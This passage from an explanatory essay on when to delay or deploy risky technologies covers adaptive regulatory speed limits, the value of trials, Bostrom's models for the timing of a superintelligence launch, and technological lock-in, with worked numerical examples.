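In the basic model the firm learns only by developing, so a firm that has reached the limit learns nothing more by waiting. If the regulator also learns, the best rule raises or lowers the limit as the regulator's beliefs change. The value of a delay then depends on whether the regulator has the expertise to learn during it.

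### A speed limit on technology

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model. The model can be pictured as a grid, with time on the horizontal axis and the level of the technology, meaning how far the firm has developed or deployed it, on the vertical axis. Waiting for a period is a step to the right, and raising the level is a step up. At any point on the grid, people know at least as much as they would at any point below it or to its left.

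Some combinations of scale and time can't be ranked by how much we learn from them. Researchers who gave a drug to a million people this year and researchers who have followed a thousand people for ten years know different things. Even if they pool their results, they may know less than researchers who have followed a million people for ten years, because some side effects are both rare and slow to appear. The model improves on the earlier ones by accounting for this. In those models, information came from time or from scale but not from the two together.

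The firm's history is a path across the grid, which can rise or stay level but never fall because the firm's moves up are irreversible. The technology is either good, in which case society gains more at higher levels, or bad, in which case society loses more at higher levels. Moving up too fast risks leaving society stuck at a high level of a bad technology, and waiting too long gives up the gains from a good one.

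An *adaptive speed limit* is a ceiling on the level of the technology in each period. The firm can choose any level up to the ceiling without paying a tax, but it cannot legally exceed it. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. Good news lets the ceiling rise faster and bad news can stop it rising, but it never falls. For example, a regulator might allow a medical AI system in ten hospitals this year and plan to allow it in a hundred next year, but stay at ten if the results are bad.

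Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that the speed limit guarantees society at least the expected payoff it would get if the regulator ran the technology itself, and that no other rule guarantees more. The guarantee holds whatever the firm privately learns, and for any firm that captures a disproportionate share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

No rule can guarantee more because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The difficult part of the proof concerns a firm that stays below the ceiling. Such a firm gives up profit today so that it won't be stuck at a high level if bad news arrives later. The regulator needs to know that this caution is good for society too. For a choice between two levels at a given date, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that

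society's gain from the lower level ≥ (1/*k*) × the firm's gain from the lower level

where *k* is a positive number that depends on how the firm's payoff relates to society's. They then extend the comparison to the whole future path. The intuition is that a firm that bears only part of the harm and still finds it worthwhile to hold back must be holding back at a point where society, which bears all of it, would gain as well.

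Theorem 2 applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Other rules can offer the same guarantee, for example by rewarding the firm for going all the way up to the ceiling. But the regulator would later want to withdraw such rewards, because without them the firm would sometimes stop early, when stopping is best for society. Theorem 2 shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. The rule is therefore time-consistent, and the regulator doesn't have to bind itself in advance. This result assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so a new government with different aims might not keep the limit.

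The model has one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out rivals. A ceiling on one firm does not restrain a competitor in another country, which can cause the same irreversible harm. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and enforce the ceiling. The theorems establish the form of the rule but not the height of the ceiling, which depends on the regulator's probabilities and on what it expects to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

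They also extend the model to include another benefit of delay: people may find ways to make a bad technology safe while they wait. They assume that finding a remedy gets no easier, and may get harder, at higher levels. The best rule is still a speed limit, with a ceiling that takes the chance of a remedy into account.

In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That evidence covers only the levels of capability developers had reached by then. In their own earlier model, moreover, an absence of disasters produces weak optimism.

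### The value of a trial

If people can learn only by doing, a small irreversible step may be worth taking for what it reveals. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) calls this benefit the *testing value* and defines it as the extra value of being able to learn from partial development when some information may also arrive with time.

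The deployment example shows how it works. Suppose that the government deploys the technology in a share *s* of the country this year, that all gains and losses are proportional to that share, and that there is a probability *r* of learning the outcome by next year. The plan is worth

1.2 + *s* + 4.8 × *r* × (1 − *s*)

The 1.2 is the value of deploying everywhere next year without learning anything, and *s* is this year's benefit. The 4.8 is the quasi-option value from the last section. The government gets this value only if it learns the outcome, and only for the part of the country that the technology hasn't reached, because it can no longer save the rest.

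- *Any trial reveals the outcome.* The government should run the smallest trial it can, and the plan is worth almost 6. The economist Myrick Freeman studied a case like this in 1984.
- *The chance of learning equals the size of the trial.* The government should deploy in about 60% of the country, for a value of 2.95.
- *Time alone gives a 20% chance of learning, and a trial adds up to another 20 points in proportion to its size.* The government should deploy in about half of the country, for a value of 2.42.

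In the last case, if the government could learn only from time, it would deploy everywhere at once, for a value of 2.2, because a 20% chance of learning isn't worth a year's lost benefit. If it can also learn from a trial, it holds back half the country, and the testing value is 2.42 − 2.2 = 0.22. Attanasi and Montesano find this effect in many cases, especially when holding back entirely would mean losing a lot of benefit. Learning by doing is usually an argument for moving faster, but here it leads a government that would otherwise have committed fully to keep part of its choice open. They also find that the testing value rises with the chance that information will arrive by itself.

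### When a trial is small enough

A trial that covers 60% of a country already commits most of the country. Attanasi and Montesano find more generally that when information comes only from use, a planner who would otherwise develop everything should always develop at least half. This result assumes that the chance of learning grows in proportion to the size of the trial. Trials can be much smaller if the first few users reveal most of what there is to know.

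Whether a trial reveals a harm depends on the kind of harm. If a product injures one user in a hundred, a trial with a few hundred people will probably show it. If it injures one in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of producing even one case, and it takes about 30,000 people to raise the chance to 95%. A harm that arises only when most people use the technology may not show up in a small trial. A trial also can't reveal a harm that appears only after it ends, however many people take part.

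A trial also has to produce knowledge that applies to the main decision. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) models how a single firm should adopt AI. He finds that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. He adds that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to the full system.

A trial that starts small may not stay small if the technology can spread without further permission. Releasing an engineered microbe in one field may amount to releasing it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. A school can end a pilot on its own computers, but it can't take the software away from pupils who have it at home.

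Koh and Sanguanmoo's rising path suggests a practical test. Since the technology can't return to a lower level, a trial leaves the main decision open only if society could tolerate staying at the trial's level permanently after bad news. People have to repeat the test before each increase in scale, because small steps can add up to full deployment without anyone deciding on it.

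## What waiting costs: models of when to launch superintelligence

In the deployment example, the government gave up a fixed benefit of 1 by waiting a year. The loss from waiting can be much larger. People whom a technology could have saved may die before it arrives, and if the world is already in danger, waiting leaves people exposed to that danger for longer. Researchers have modelled these losses in detail for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long people alive today should want to wait for it if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives.

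### State risk and step risk

Most of these models use a distinction between *state risks* and *step risks*, which the philosopher Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given state. Nuclear war is an example, because the chance that one has happened grows with every decade that countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes once, from making a particular advance, however fast people make it. An example is the chance that a newly launched superintelligence turns on its makers.

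A year's delay always adds a year of state risk, but it reduces step risk only if somebody uses the year to make the step safer.

Binder put the two together in 2021, in a model that assumes humanity faces a small constant chance of extinction each year, λ. At any time it can launch a superintelligence. The launch causes extinction with probability *P*, and otherwise it ends the background danger for good. *P* falls as safety research goes on. If the only aim is survival, the value of launching at time *t* is the chance of lasting until then multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

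e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *P*)

Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of a good launch from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. Humanity should then wait if the chance of extinction from other causes during that year is below 1.1%, and launch if it is above. If the launch risk *P* falls at a steady proportional rate *r*, and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is λ, humanity should launch once *P* has fallen to λ/(λ + *r*). If λ is 0.1% and *P* falls by a tenth each year, that threshold is about 1%.

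The threshold depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9%. Bostrom's paper extends this by counting the deaths of individuals.

### The 97% threshold

The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during a dangerous operation but will also die if she keeps putting it off. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

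His simplest model offers two choices: launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a friendly superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

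which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is a break-even point for one comparison, and Bostrom does not recommend launching at that risk. In an online reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the model leaves out many things that matter. One is the option of launching later. A patient might prefer surgery today with a 90% chance of death to no surgery at all, but she would be foolish to have it today if the odds will be much better next year.

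The figure also depends on everyone getting the longer life. If only one in ten people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would be about 25%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for launching later. The best waiting time is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

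where:

- *t** is the number of years to wait before launching.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If it falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a yearly fall of 20% gives *r* = 0.223.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, here 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.

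If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The table shows the results when a launch today would carry a 50% risk.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | People alive today who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 9% |

In the middle row, launching today gives an average life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 7.3 years raises it to about 1,060, even though one person in six dies before the launch.

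The formula comes from weighing up one more short delay. During a delay, some people die who would otherwise have had a chance at the long life. That loss is proportional to *m*₀ and to the chance that the launch goes well. But the launch also gets safer, and this gain is proportional to *r* and to the risk that remains. (People also live through the delay itself, which is worth a little.) Early on, there is a lot of risk left to remove, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the two sides balance when the launch risk reaches

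*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The initial risk *p*₀ does not appear here, because whether to wait another month depends on how dangerous a launch would be now, not on how dangerous it used to be. A world that starts at 80% risk and one that starts at 50% should both launch at the same risk, but the first takes longer to get there. For the same reason, people who redo the calculation each year with the same death rates and rate of progress will arrive at the same launch date each time.

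If safety research makes no progress, *r* is zero and *P** is 97%, the threshold from the simplest model. That threshold therefore applies only if waiting never makes a launch safer.

The wait is short when progress on safety is either very slow or very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by less than about 2.3% a year, a year of research saves fewer lives than are lost by waiting, and people should launch at once. If the risk falls by 90% a year, they should wait less than two years, because little risk remains by then. The longest wait from a 50% start is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year. The advice to launch at once when progress is very slow follows from the arithmetic, but it is uncomfortable because it means that people who fail to make a technology safer should accept more danger from it.

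### What the answer is sensitive to

If success would extend life far beyond an ordinary lifespan, adding even more years barely changes the best time to launch, because people can have nearly all of those years after a short wait. When the risk falls by 20% a year, the formula puts the best launch point at a risk of 9.8% if success brings 1,400 years, and 10.1% if it brings immortality. One reader objected that 1,400 years is an arbitrary figure and that a million or a billion would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases, but the formula does not support that second claim. Lowering the figure has somewhat more effect, and if success brought only 60 years, the best wait would grow from 7.3 years to about 12.

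Bostrom then adds three complications in turn. He discounts future years by 3% a year, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and assumes that people value each extra year less the more years they already have. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the initial risk is 50%.

| What the model includes | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
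|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting added | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Better life after launch added | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years added | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves at a moderate or fast rate, these choices change the wait by a few years at most. When it improves slowly, the wait can range from nothing to almost three decades depending on these choices. The model therefore can't give much guidance to someone who expects slow progress, as many people who want a long pause do.

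The length of the wait depends a good deal on the death rate *m*₀, which differs from person to person. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 20% a year, the formula gives a wait of about two years for someone with ten years left to live and nine years for someone with sixty. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward.

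### A short pause once the system exists

So far, safety research has made progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects rapid gains once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Until then, they can study only weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. He expects the gains to slow later as the easier problems run out.

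He therefore splits the wait into Phase 1, which lasts until the system exists, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause before developers deploy it widely. In most of his scenarios, the launch risk falls by 5% or 10% a year in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% over the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

In one scenario, the system is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and the slower rates are both 5%. The risk falls to about 39% by the time the system arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, ending exactly when the two fast stages end, and the risk at launch is about 20%. If the initial risk is 5%, the best pause lasts 3.6 months, ending when the fastest stage ends. The best pauses therefore depend closely on the schedule Bostrom chose. He offers it as an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly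 safety research would go with such a system available.

If people can also speed up Phase 1, the best plan in many of Bostrom's scenarios is to hurry through it. In the same scenario, they should skip the five years if they can, then pause for 1.3 years. They would arrive five years sooner but launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

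This advice works only if the final pause happens. People who hurry through Phase 1 and then find they can't pause would have given up the slow gains of Phase 1 without getting the faster gains of the pause, and would launch at 50%. Bostrom says the length of Phase 1 is hard to change because it depends on technical difficulty and competition-driven investment. The same competition could make the pause hard to keep. The model also places all the risk from the new system at the moment of launch, so it doesn't cover a system that could do serious damage while researchers are still testing it.

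Conditions outside the laboratory could also change during the pause. Systems close to superintelligence might make waiting more dangerous by helping people make biological weapons or set off a war, while new medicines might make it safer. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause is 2.2 years. It falls to 1.3 years if the death rate doubles when Phase 2 begins. If the death rate instead drops immediately to 1/1,400, the best pause is 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

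### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom's last model drops the earlier models' assumption that people know how risky a launch would be. When the system first exists, its true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails the test 30% of the time.

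The average risk across the seven possibilities is 50%. If researchers could run one test straight away, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. One test helps separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but it does little to distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% risk.

With tests like these, people should use a rule to decide after each result whether to launch or keep working, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the five-year scenario, the average wait under this rule is 1.1 years if the true risk is 1% when the system arrives, and 5.5 years if it is 99%.

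Tests can make the average wait longer or shorter. In the five-year scenario, they raise the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In a scenario where the system already exists and safety work slows down less, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both scenarios because they can delay systems that fail the tests without waiting needlessly to launch those that pass.

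The gains are small, between 0.06% and 3.6% of expected utility across the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to the crude and infrequent tests he assumed. He also points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### How a pause can backfire

In Bostrom's models, a single decision-maker can choose the launch date. He then lists more than a dozen ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

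If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. People may also stop listening to campaigners who call for a pause and fail to get it, if no catastrophe follows.

A pause may also lead developers to move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If it exempts national security, AI research may shift from companies to armed forces, with less openness and more interest in weapons. Enforcing a strict pause might require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarian rule.

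A pause also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI. The pause may never end, or hardware and algorithms may keep improving during it, so that progress is explosive once it ends.

He thinks these dangers vary with the kind of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, though he says current leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer, which also makes it more likely to outlast its purpose. A worldwide ban could stop work from moving abroad, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere.

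One reader called most of this list straw men, because many of the items describe a pause that fails to stop development, and problems with a pause that people evade don't show that a well-enforced one would be bad. That is a fair objection to the items about secret programmes and the growing stock of hardware, but it doesn't address the worries about enforcement and permanence, which grow more serious as the pause becomes more effective. The list also contains no probabilities, so it can't show that pausing is worse than carrying on. Bostrom doesn't claim it does, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

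### If future generations count

The models so far count only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call *person-affecting*. The answer is very different if all the people who might live later also count. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can then be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

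This result depends on humanity being safe while it waits. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the gain. Binder's model includes this background risk. The table compares it with Bostrom's model, using an initial launch risk of 50% in both and a background risk of 0.1% a year in Binder's.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Bostrom: wait | Bostrom: risk at launch | Binder: wait | Binder: risk at launch |
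|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 21 years | 0.4% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 8 years | 0.1% |

Most of the gap comes from the yearly risk of waiting, which is a 2.5% chance of death for someone who cares about their own life and a 0.1% chance of extinction for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. So a person can accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about medicine and safety research and still want to wait for decades.

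Many of the paper's critics object to this narrow focus. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits the advice to hurry through Phase 1 better than the rest of the paper, where the best choice is often to hold back a finished system. Another critic points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of living for ever.

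Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to study the parts one at a time. He had planned to analyse the other part too, but set that work aside and says he may never return to it.

That defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but readers can easily miss the qualification. Jan Kulveit, another critic, predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support a vague sense that speeding up is good. Clark (2026) introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the words "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense at the very end.

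### What people alive today want

Kulveit also argued that the paper misdescribes the people it does count, because most of them want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world to carry on after them.

Bostrom had considered people's concern for their children and other relatives, and he thinks its effects on the preferred launch date roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom agreed that the wish for the world not to end is separate and belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

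Even a weak wish to help future generations makes a large difference to how long people would wait. One reader took the case where the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best selfish wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who would give up a tenth of that for future generations could wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%. This seems the most damaging test of the paper's conclusion, because it keeps Bostrom's model and assumes only a small sacrifice. Near the best selfish date, the average person loses little by waiting longer, while humanity's chance of survival keeps rising.

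Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the certain killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone faced the same odds. Both points explain why the certain killing is repugnant without making the gamble attractive.

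Other readers said that the paper neglects other ways to live longer. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, or people might have their bodies frozen in the hope that doctors can later revive them. Bostrom agrees that either would justify waiting longer, and his models show how much longer the wait should be if death rates fall. But he doesn't estimate how likely either is, and says in his replies only that progress on ageing has been slow and that few people sign up for freezing. The omission matters most if the system is 10 or 20 years away, because medicine then has more time to advance.

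The models also treat death as the worst possible result. One critic argued that a superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If outcomes worse than death are likely enough, a failed launch has negative value, and people should launch later or not at all.

### When the danger depends on how long people run the technology

Bostrom and Binder both treat the launch as a single step. The economist Charles Jones instead treats AI as a state risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction each year that people run it, and a planner chooses when to stop. Bostrom notes in his summary that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

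To see why in a simplified case, suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that stopping it ends both the growth and the risk. Suppose also that people today value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. The planner should stop when that multiple reaches ten, because beyond that point a 1% chance of losing everything outweighs another 10% of consumption.

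- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the multiple rises slowly. The planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33%.
- If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the multiple rises quickly. The planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising consumption. People who are already rich gain little from more goods, but they still gain from living longer. Bostrom's tolerance for risk is high for the same reason, since his models include longer lives as well as greater wealth.

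Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later extended with Philip Trammell, gives a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on how long anyone lives. It suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Richer societies spend a larger share of their income on safety, so faster growth could get humanity through this period sooner and could improve its long-run chances of survival, even if it raises the danger in the short run.

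For example, a 50-year dangerous period with a 1% yearly risk of extinction carries a total risk of about 39%. If faster growth halves the period but raises the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total falls to about 31%. Halving the period lowers the total risk as long as the yearly risk less than doubles.

The argument works because the danger is a state risk, meaning one that builds up over time. If the danger lies in a single launch, reaching the launch in half the time does not make it safer, and safety researchers have half as long to prepare. Hurrying would then reduce the launch risk only if the extra wealth paid for more safety work than researchers would have done in the lost years.

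## How a delay changes the choice that was postponed

A decision-maker's options often change during a delay, although most of the models so far assume that they stay the same. While a government waits, firms may sell the technology anyway, or a crisis may push the government into using it before the results are in.

The deployment example gives a sense of how much of this a government should tolerate. Deploying now was worth 2.2, and waiting was worth 6 because the government would learn the outcome before choosing. Now suppose that events force it to deploy during the delay with probability *q*. It then takes the gamble late and without having learned anything, an outcome worth 1.2. Waiting is therefore worth

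6 × (1 − *q*) + 1.2 × *q* = 6 − 4.8*q*

and beats acting now only while *q* is below about 0.79. That is a generous margin, but it depends on the government learning the outcome for certain. With the test that is right 80% of the time, the limit falls to 0.62. The risk also builds up. If the answer takes several years to arrive and the chance of being forced is 20% a year, the total reaches 79% after seven years.

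A government may instead keep the power to refuse but find that refusing has become expensive, perhaps because it must now compensate people. If refusing after bad news costs *c*, waiting is worth 6 − 0.4*c*, which is still better than deploying now if *c* is below 9.5.

Delays change choices in at least four ways:

- A technology already in use improves as more people adopt it, and the alternatives fall behind.
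- People build businesses and careers on the interim arrangement and resist ending it.
- The inputs to a restricted technology pile up, so that it can leap forward when the restriction ends. This is called an *overhang*.
- Advances elsewhere make one of the options pointless.

### How early adoption settles a choice

The economist Brian Arthur modelled the effect of early adoption in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else chooses it too, and a small reward for switching would persuade nobody.

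*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the full model, in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of the buyers are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Each technology has *increasing returns*, meaning that it is worth more to a new buyer the more people have already chosen it. This can happen because makers learn from experience or because users gain from sharing a standard. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Path dependence*, a railway benefits more from a track gauge that many connecting railways use.

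Suppose that an R-type values A at 10 and B at 5, that an S-type values them the other way round, and that every earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone. One possible run goes like this:

| Buyer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
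| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |

The eighth buyer prefers B but chooses A, because A is three buyers ahead. Every later buyer will also choose A, whichever they prefer, so A's lead can only grow. This is *lock-in*, in which earlier choices put the alternative at too great a disadvantage to be adopted. B would have won in the same way if it had got three ahead. Until one option leads by three, each buyer is equally likely to choose either, so the lead follows a random walk. It takes nine buyers on average for one option to get three ahead.

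A regulator who plans to choose between A and B later should worry about how many people will buy in the meantime. With these numbers, the market is still open 56% of the time after five buyers, but less than 6% of the time after 21.

Delay also raises the price of changing course. At the start, somebody who wanted B to win could guarantee it by paying R-types a total of just over 9 to choose B. If A is 100 buyers ahead, reopening the market means paying the next 98 buyers a total of about 10,000 to choose B.

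The better technology may not win. If S-types valued B at 12 instead of 10, people would be better off on average with everyone using B, but A would still take the market in three cases out of seven. Arthur also found that buyers can make the lock-in worse by trying to anticipate what later buyers will do.

The result depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples of diminishing returns, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If both technologies behave like that, each new buyer makes the leader less attractive, the two end up sharing the market, and a late decision does much less harm.

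### The case of light-water reactors

Nuclear power is the best-known application of the model. Most of the world's power reactors are *light-water* reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas or heavy water. Cowan (1990) notes in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that people considered light water inferior to other technologies, and attributes its dominance largely to a head start.

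That head start came from the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and invested heavily in light-water engineering. Its first nuclear submarine was launched in 1954. The first full-scale civilian power station in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened three years later with a light-water reactor from the same naval programme. In the 1960s two American manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, sold light-water stations at fixed prices that proved to be below cost, and orders followed. By the time rival designs were ready for the market, utilities could compare them with a reactor that had years more operating experience.

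A later account in Nuclear Engineering International also attributes the choice to factors outside the technology, and adds that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. A government that put off choosing a design in 1955 would have had several serious candidates. Ten years later the same designs would still have been nominally available, but one was much cheaper to buy, easier to insure and easier to find engineers for. By then the navy had settled much of the question, for reasons that had little to do with generating electricity.

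### Is harmful lock-in common?

Arthur's model shows that a market can lock in an inferior technology, but not how often that happens. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think it is rare. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they point out that history can shape an outcome harmlessly, as when a country drives on the left. People can also make a sensible choice and regret it once they know more, which is bad luck rather than a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a failure only if people could have known about a better path at the time and could have taken it for a net gain.

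They then argue that the famous examples don't meet this standard. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, repeats the usual two, the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis traced much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard to a wartime navy study in which its inventor, August Dvorak, seems to have been involved. A more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. Early VHS tapes could hold a whole film, unlike early Betamax tapes, and many buyers cared more about this than about picture quality.

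Liebowitz and Margolis also argue on theoretical grounds that if a technology is much better, somebody can profit by getting it over the early hurdle, for example by lending machines, discounting the first sales or building an adapter. Arthur rules this out by assuming that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody owns them. In the run above, an owner of B would have been willing to spend 9 to win the whole market. Buyers in Arthur's model also cannot delay their choice until they see which technology does better.

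This reply seems right about consumer products that compete through ordinary sales, but it is weaker for reactors. The main early buyer was a navy with its own needs, a demonstration plant was very expensive, and no single firm stood to collect the gains from a better design. Still, nobody can say with confidence that gas-cooled reactors would have done better with the same funding. Britain built a fleet of them, with long delays and large cost overruns.

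For someone deciding whether to postpone, the dispute matters less than it may appear. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether the market chose badly given what people knew at the time. A government that defers a decision expects to know more later and wants to be able to switch then. A choice that was reasonable in 1955 can be prohibitively expensive to reverse in 1975, so lock-in can defeat the purpose of deferring even where Liebowitz and Margolis would find no market failure.

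### People who come to depend on the delay

An interim arrangement can gain supporters even if the technology does not improve. In 1998 the US Congress barred states and cities from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years and set up a commission to study how to tax electronic commerce. The commission reported in 2000 but lacked the two-thirds majority that the law required for its recommendations. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. By then, ending the ban would have meant a new charge on almost every household, whereas relatively few people would have noticed such a charge in 1998.

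The people who gain from an interim arrangement are usually easy to organise because they already share an employer, trade association or funding programme. They often also know the most about the subject, so governments ask them whether the arrangement should continue. Some treaties try to limit this problem with a clause under which nothing done during the delay strengthens anyone's claim.

### Overhang and a pause in AI

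Restricting a technology does not create vested interests in using it, but it can make later advances more sudden. Bostrom's list of ways a pause in AI could backfire included the possibility that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the pause. If governments stopped companies from training larger models for two years, a company could then use two years of these improvements to train a far more powerful model in one step.

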